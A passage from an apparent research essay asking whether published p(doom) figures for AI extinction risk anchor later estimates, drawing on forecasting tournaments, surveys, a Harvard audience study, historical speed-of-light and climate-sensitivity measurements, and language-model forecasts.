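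The AI experts lowered their estimates during the tournament. At the start, when they forecast alone, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the experts' median had fallen to 3% and the superforecasters' to 0.38%. In log-odds, the experts' median moved more than a quarter of the way towards the superforecasters' starting median, while the superforecasters' moved slightly away from the experts'.

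That would fit with the lower numbers having led the experts to reduce their estimates. But the experts had also heard the superforecasters' reasons, and Karger mentions that AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which might have reassured them. The change would be statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but the participants had spent months arguing with one another, so they were not, and Karger puts little weight on it.

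### What other people's probabilities do

Lightning and coin flips are facts about the world, while a p(doom) is somebody's opinion. Pirla (2024), in *A psychological model of collective risk perceptions*, proposes a formula for what people do with other people's opinions about a risk. They start from the average of the probabilities they have heard, *p*, then imagine higher and lower values and adjust. Their own estimate is

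*p* + *θ*(1 − *p* − *p*^*β*).

The size of the adjustment depends on *θ* (theta), which grows with the standard deviation of the opinions, because people who hear conflicting numbers consider a wider range of possibilities. *β* (beta) is below 1 for optimists, who give more weight to the lower values, and above 1 for pessimists.

The formula makes a surprising prediction about lists of p(doom) figures. For example, two readers who are neither optimists nor pessimists each have a *β* of 1, and for simplicity we can set *θ* equal to the standard deviation.

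| Figures the reader sees | Average | Standard deviation | Reader's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 10%, 15% | 10% | 4.1 points | 13% |
| 1%, 1%, 3%, 35% | 10% | 16.7 points | 23% |

Both readers start from 10%, but the one who sees more disagreement ends up more worried. There is much more room above 10% than below it, so a reader who considers numbers far from 10% in both directions moves up. The reader of the second list arrives at 23%, even though three of the four people on it think the risk is 3% or less.

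If readers start from an ordinary average of the figures they see, adding Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to a list will affect them far more than adding David Thorstad's one in five million, because the highest figures have the most influence on that average.

Pirla tested the model's main assumptions in an online study of 357 people and found support for them. The study wasn't about AI, and the model describes people who have little to go on besides what others think, so it fits a newcomer reading a list of famous names better than it fits Joseph Carlsmith. It also doesn't distinguish anchoring from deference, since starting from the average opinion is sensible for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

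### The Harvard audience

Kestin and Soares measured changes in people's p(doom) directly at the Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, of whom 129 filled in the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. The results cover the 89 people whose before and after responses could be matched.

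The median estimate among the 89 respondents rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The paper reports this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range, but the typical change was smaller. A median taken from ranges can only stay the same or jump to another range. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 respondents chose the same range both times.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

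| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | No change | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

One more person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, also gave a higher estimate afterwards. The groups started from similar estimates, so the differences between them arose during the event. The result for experts is based on two people.

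This pattern fits anchoring, but it would fit good arguments equally well, because only the newcomers were hearing them for the first time. Kestin and Soares add that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign of real learning. But people also become more confident when everyone around them seems to agree, and 93% of this audience already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

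The organisers can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of Soares's evident certainty, because everyone in the room was exposed to both. To do that, they would have needed one audience that heard the case with no indication of how likely he thought disaster was, and another that learned only his estimate. They would also have needed a control group, such as people who answered the same questions before and after a lecture on something else. Without one, we can't know how many people would have changed their answers just because they had to answer twice, or because they felt they ought to after listening for an hour. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possibility of social pressure, though the answers were anonymous.

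Part of any anchoring would have happened before the first survey. The book's title is itself a forecast, and a nearly certain one.

The answer options may also have influenced the estimates. The seven ranges were divided at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, each with a verbal description, up to "near certain" for the highest. Nearly all the headline figures fall in the lowest two ranges. A respondent who agreed with the XPT's AI experts, at 3%, had to choose "very unlikely or impossible", the same option as someone who thought the whole idea absurd. Anyone who looked to the scale for a hint about what answer was normal would have found 40% to 60% in the middle. The survey of college graduates shows how much a question's format can affect the answers.

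Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the paper, so he had an interest in a large effect. The paper prints its questions and lists most of these weaknesses. The results show that an hour with a persuasive speaker made a self-selected audience somewhat more worried.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask several hundred AI experts to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, and randomly assign each one to see 5% (the AI researchers' median), 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) or no figure before answering. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in what they know and believe, so any difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the figures.

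The anchoring index measures the effect by dividing the difference between the two groups' median estimates by the difference between the figures they saw. An index of 0 means the figures made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the figures. In the wheel-of-fortune study, the groups that saw 10 and 65 gave median estimates of 25 and 45, so the index was 20/55, or 0.36.

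For small probabilities it is better to do this in log-odds. Suppose one group's median is 3%. Whether the other group's is 0.03% or 0.0003%, the difference is about three percentage points, although the second answer is a hundred times lower. In log-odds, the index is

[L(median after 5%) − L(median after 0.38%)] / [L(5%) − L(0.38%)],

where L(*x*) = ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

The denominator of the index is −2.94 − (−5.57), or about 2.62. If the experts who saw 5% gave a median of 4%, and those who saw 0.38% gave 2%, the numerator would be −3.18 − (−3.89), or about 0.71, and the index would be 0.71/2.62, or 0.27. The wheel-of-fortune result is 0.32 when recalculated in log-odds, so the numbers shown would affect experts' estimates of extinction risk nearly as much as they affected that study's estimates about the United Nations.

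The group that sees no figure is the baseline for measuring how far each figure moves people's estimates. If that group's median were 3%, seeing 5% would have moved estimates 56% of the way from 3% to 5%, while seeing 0.38% would have moved them only 20% of the way from 3% to 0.38%. Experts might dismiss a figure that is far from their own.

An index of 0.27 would still not prove that the experts had done anything wrong, because both figures come from people who might know something, and some movement towards them could be reasonable deference. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests a way round this problem. Language models estimate quantities after seeing a number that is too high or too low. In some versions the number comes from an unrelated random-number generator, and in others the same number comes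 from "a reliable reference source". Subtracting the index for random numbers from the index for the reliable source shows how much the source matters.

The same comparison would work with experts. Two more groups would each see a number from a random-number generator, 5% for one and 0.38% for the other, and say whether the true probability was higher or lower before giving their own estimates. If their medians were 3.3% and 2.6%, the index for random numbers would be 0.09. This would have to be anchoring, because a random number is not evidence. The remaining 0.18 would come from the experts' trust in the source. Some of that could be anchoring too, because people may trust a source more than it deserves, so 0.09 would be the minimum for anchoring.

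The two published figures come from different groups and different questions. Experts might move towards 5% because they respect AI researchers more than superforecasters, or discount it because the survey counted disempowerment as well as extinction. It would be cleaner, and would require no deception, to show some people a high answer and others a low one, both real answers that individual members of the same panel gave to the same question.

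The experiment would need many people because experts disagree so much already. Suppose their answers in log-odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, roughly the spread among the XPT's AI experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.71, the researchers would need about 190 people in each group if they compared averages, or about 300 if they compared medians. The XPT had 32 AI experts in total. But 2,778 researchers answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which already assigned its question wordings at random, so adding a figure to some of the forms would have taken almost no extra work.

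Asking the same people which policies they support would also be useful. Karger suggests that people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten might still agree on what to do, such as making AI companies legally liable for harm. If the experts who saw 5% gave higher probabilities than those who saw 0.38% but wanted the same laws, the figures would have changed how they expressed their worry without changing how worried they were.

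The hardest problem is that most AI experts have already seen the famous figures, so an experiment can only measure the effect of seeing a number such as 5% again. A low index might mean that published figures never had much influence, or that they had already influenced the experts years earlier. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by choosing a danger that doesn't yet have a famous number. titotal's example of mirror bacteria would work if the experiment took place before a prominent report gave an estimate.

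## How copying can be told apart from real agreement

Physicists have sometimes agreed closely on a number that later turned out to be wrong, and their published results show how copying can look to an outsider. In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac (2022) retells a story popular among measurement specialists. A retired ship's captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day at noon and sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets that clock by the captain's gun, so the two always agree, even though both could be an hour off.

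### The speed of light, 1935 to 1950

In 1935, Francis Pease and Fred Pearson published the result of an experiment that Albert Michelson had begun before his death. They put the speed of light at 299,774 km per second, give or take 6, and claimed more precision than anyone before them. For six years, physicists with different equipment got almost the same answer, but the values jumped after the Second World War.

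| Published | Measured by | Speed (km/s) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ±6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | ±15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ±10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ±14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | ±9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | ±2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 |

The modern value is 299,792.458 km/s, so the first four results were all between 16 and 22 km/s too low. They also agreed more closely than expected, spanning only 5 km/s when independent errors of the stated size would typically have spread them over more than 20 km/s.

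In 1957, Raymond Birge, the physicist whose recommended value of 299,776 became the standard in 1942, tried to explain why eight results from six investigators had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He suggested that every precise experiment starts with faults that put its results far from the accepted value, and that the investigator looks for these faults until the result comes close to that value. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. In this account, investigators correct real faults without cheating or copying anyone's number, but the published value determines when they stop looking.

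The eight results came from four completely different methods, which would normally be good evidence that they were right. A survey, a chain of six probabilities and a philosopher's judgement have all put the risk from AI at 5% or 10%, but the people behind them could still have stopped adjusting when the answer looked normal, so the difference in methods isn't enough to show that the agreement is real.

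Physicists now guard against this with blind analysis. In one version, a computer adds a secret number to the result and removes it only when the team has finished looking for errors. Someone estimating p(doom) in steps could do something similar by giving the probabilities to a colleague, who multiplies them and publishes whatever comes out.

British engineers guiding bombers by radar found that the old value for the speed of light gave consistently wrong distances. Carl Aslakson, who was surveying land with an American radar system, had the same problem and checked his equipment and calculations before suspecting the value itself. His data implied 299,792.4 km/s. He learned only afterwards that the Army Map Service had made its own analysis, in which Mary Jane Camplair's calculation implied 299,792.3 km/s. Their agreement is far better evidence than the agreement before the war, because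 neither was trying to match the other's number.

Overconfidence of this kind is common in physics. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined 306 estimates of the properties of particles and found that 7% fell outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside the interval ranged from 7% to 57%. Recommended values for physical constants also tended to jump, often beyond the error range of the previous recommendation. Overconfidence alone could produce those jumps, so they don't prove that anyone was following earlier results.

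Richard Feynman described a more gradual correction in a 1974 speech. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later values rose a little at a time because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were far above Millikan's than when they were close to it. Feynman gave no figures. Measurements of the speed of light, which are better documented, stayed steady and then jumped. Slow drift may therefore be a sign of copying, but copying can happen without it.

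### A climate range that lasted for decades

Climate sensitivity is the amount the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 1979, an American panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it at 1.5–4.5°C, and the same range appeared in one assessment after another. In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an "anchoring device", meaning that it gave scientists and policymakers a stable estimate to rely on.

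According to Lahn's *Boundary Objects*, modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models, and the range summarised the models' results. By 1995, the chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was presenting the range to governments as a key finding about the climate itself. Policymakers then wanted better estimates of climate sensitivity, which encouraged scientists to treat it as a property of the climate too. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues warned in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's numbers for expected outcomes were becoming anchored in policymakers' minds, at the expense of more extreme possibilities.

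The IPCC raised the lower end of its likely range for warming from doubled CO2 to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C, using evidence from ancient climates and recorded warming as well as models. Its best estimate was 3°C, the middle of the 1979 range of 1.5–4.5°C. The earlier figure had lasted partly because it was convenient, but it was still about right. Similarly, even if researchers keep answering 5% for p(doom) out of habit, that wouldn't show that 5% is wrong.

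### Whether the famous estimates are too close together

Birge's comparison can be written as a ratio. For *n* estimates *x*ᵢ with stated errors σᵢ and a weighted average of *x̄*, it is

*R* = √[Σ((*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)/σᵢ)² / (*n* − 1)].

*R* will be near 1 if the estimates are about as scattered as their errors imply, and well below 1 if they are suspiciously close together. For the four results from 1935 to 1941, *R* is about 0.2.

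Few people state an error for their p(doom), but Toby Ord said his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Suppose the same applies to five well-known figures: Ord's 10%, Carlsmith's 5%, the Future Fund's 5.8%, Bengio's 20%, and 15% for Hinton (the midpoint of his 10–20%). If a factor of three is one standard deviation, *R* (calculated on logarithms) is 0.54, so the five figures are spread about half as widely as their errors predict, much like Birge's eight. If Ord instead meant a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth, *R* is an unremarkable 0.89.

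The choice of estimates matters even more. Adding David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million to the five raises *R* from 0.54 to about 5. Famous estimates therefore can't be used to tell copying from real agreement, because they may have become famous for being in the familiar range.

Groups that nobody selected by their answers provide a fairer test. Among the AI researchers who answered the plain extinction question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The forecasts in the XPT were also extremely scattered. These estimates are much too far apart to show the kind of agreement Birge found, but they could still have moved partway towards a published number.

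### Why the researchers' median stays at 5%

An estimate that stays the same while the evidence changes may also be a sign of copying. The median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes in the AI Impacts surveys was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, a period that began with AI beating a champion at Go and ended with GPT-4. Other results changed a lot between the last two surveys.

| Result | 2022 | 2023 |
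|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability | 14% | 9% |
| Share of respondents giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2060 | 2047 |

The last row is some evidence against the theory that respondents repeated earlier results. AI Impacts had published the date as well as the 5%, yet the date moved by 13 years, after moving by only one in the previous six years. But the 5% got more publicity, so respondents after 2016 could have copied it and ignored the date.

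The median stayed the same, but the mean and the share of respondents giving at least 10% both fell, so opinion was not stable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that including more conferences in the 2023 survey had no notable effect on opinion.

The median probably stayed at 5% because people choose round numbers. In 2023, 42% of respondents answered below 5% and 38% answered 10% or more, so the other 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%. At least 8% of all respondents must have said exactly 5%, or the median would have been higher, and the true share is probably closer to 20%. With so many identical answers, the median would have fallen only if another 8% of respondents had answered below 5%, and risen only if about 12% had moved from 5% to 10% or more. In 2022, when 48% already answered 10% or more, a further shift of two or three points could have doubled the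 median.

Rounding can hide large changes in what people privately think. Suppose everyone rounds to the nearest of 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Anyone whose private estimate is between 3% and 7.5% says 5%, so the median private estimate could more than double, from 3.1% to 7.4%, without changing the published median.

The other famous median, 10% for the question about losing control of AI, could easily have been lower. In 2023, 51.4% of the 661 people who saw that question answered 10% or more. If ten people in that majority had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

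Rounding explains why the number stays the same, but not why so many people choose 5% rather than 1% or 0.1%. People may use 5% as a default for "unlikely but possible", in which case repeating the same question would keep producing it. Two changes in wording each shifted the same researchers' answers about dates by more than an eventful year of AI progress did. When asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, they typically gave one 17 years away, but when the survey named the years and asked for probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away. Asking about the automation of all occupations, instead of all tasks, moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2116.

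People who give round answers can still respond to evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2% for 2100 under slow AI progress and 10% under rapid progress, though the experts may have moved from one convenient number to the next.

The anonymised answers from 2023 are public, so anyone can count how many people said exactly 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50%. One year's counts would show how common rounding is but not what caused it, so comparing counts from before and after the headline figures became famous would be more useful. Copying should make 5% and 10% more common relative to other round answers such as 1%, 2% and 20%, while a habit of rounding should leave those proportions much the same.

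### People who are unlikely to have met the figures

People can't copy a number they have never seen, so one way to detect copying is to compare people who probably knew the famous figures with people who probably didn't. In the 2023 survey, even respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5% for extinction. The college graduates surveyed after the XPT, few of whom are likely to have followed the debate closely, also gave single-digit percentages. People can apparently arrive at similar figures without having read the famous ones, at least when they are asked for a percentage in a survey.

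Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measures exposure more directly. Of the AI experts who took part, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and a third said the same of the alignment problem, the basic question of how to make AI do what people intend. But the survey didn't collect probability estimates, so it can't show whether estimates from the experts who knew these ideas would cluster around 5% or 10%.

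Even if a survey asked for probabilities, a higher average among well-read people wouldn't be enough to show copying, because they may be more worried without having copied anyone. Copying should also bring their answers closer together, so researchers would need to check the spread of answers too.

The XPT and the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project offer conflicting evidence on whether knowing other people's estimates leads forecasters to agree. The XPT's 15 generalists, who probably knew the published estimates best, largely agreed in their estimates for 2100, but the worried and sceptical groups in the follow-up stayed far apart after weeks of discussion. Neither result isolates the effect of having seen someone else's estimate.

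### What 241 language models answered

The famous figures probably appear many times in the training data of large language models, because that data includes so much published text. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the plain extinction question from the 2023 survey. Each model answered five times, without web access.

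| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models' answers are far closer together than the researchers'. Averaging each model's five answers explains only a small part of this. Based on the consistency Kauk reports between runs, the standard deviation of single answers would be about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

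Several other results suggest that the models were repeating what people have written. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Making them reason for longer hardly changed their estimates, though it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave. The newer half of the models agreed more closely than the older half, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of human writing, shaped by how developers train models to behave.

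The models' answer was 10%, while researchers asked the same question gave a median of 5%, so the models weren't simply recalling the survey's result. Ten percent is the median for the loss-of-control wording, Ord's figure for AI and the bottom of Hinton's range, so it may be the number most often mentioned in discussions of the subject. When asked for the most likely cause of a catastrophe, the models' answer was loss of control 88% of the time.

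More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0% among the cheapest to 13.2% among the most expensive. Kauk suggests that capable models' estimates may be starting to reflect information about their own abilities. The higher estimates may also just reflect more exposure to the literature on AI risk. Kauk proposes training models on text without any published estimates and checking whether they still answer 10%. Until someone does this, adding the 241 answers to a list of expert opinions would mostly count human opinions again.

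### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The AI forecasters Harford described work more carefully than this. They belong to the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table compares the models' forecasts from September 2026 with the answers the institute's panel of human experts gave to a similar question in May and June. Both questions concern an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

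| Deadline | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Harford gave the figure for 2050 as less than 5%. AIRO makes new forecasts every week, so this may come from a later one.

The four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute allows only one model from each family, but two companies made all four. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, which means three of the four were fairly close together.

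These models can also look up other people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources and submits a short rationale with its probabilities. A model researching AI catastrophes will probably find the expert panel's forecasts, p(doom) lists and perhaps AIRO's own earlier results. The models' forecast for 2050 is three times the panel's, so they weren't just repeating it. But many famous p(doom) figures are higher than the panel's, and a model that mixed the two would also end up between them.

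The institute's case for AIRO rests on accuracy. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting, and the institute calls automated forecasts a promising supplement to human ones. But accuracy does not show that a model's forecasts are independent of human ones. A model that perfectly copied the best human forecaster would be just as accurate and would add no new information.

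A better test is whether adding the model's forecasts makes human forecasts more accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this with questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Its AI system was less accurate than the market, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone. So a model trained on human writing can contribute something new. Nobody can run the same test on human extinction, and success with ordinary questions may not carry over.

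People and models also seem to make overlapping errors about AI progress, a topic closer to p(doom). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, finds that AI forecasters also underestimate progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. If models share people's mistakes about how fast AI is improving, they probably also share some of people's mistakes about its dangers.

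AIRO's forecasts change with assumptions about AI. When the models assumed faster progress over the next six months than they had forecast, their estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high. This suggests that they aren't just repeating a fixed number, but it is weak evidence of good judgement. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

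The institute could measure part of the influence of published estimates by running each model twice, once with its usual search results and once with every page that contains a p(doom) or a similar forecast removed. If the two runs gave different estimates, the removed pages would be the cause. If the estimates stayed the same, the models might have reached their own conclusions or learned the famous figures in training.
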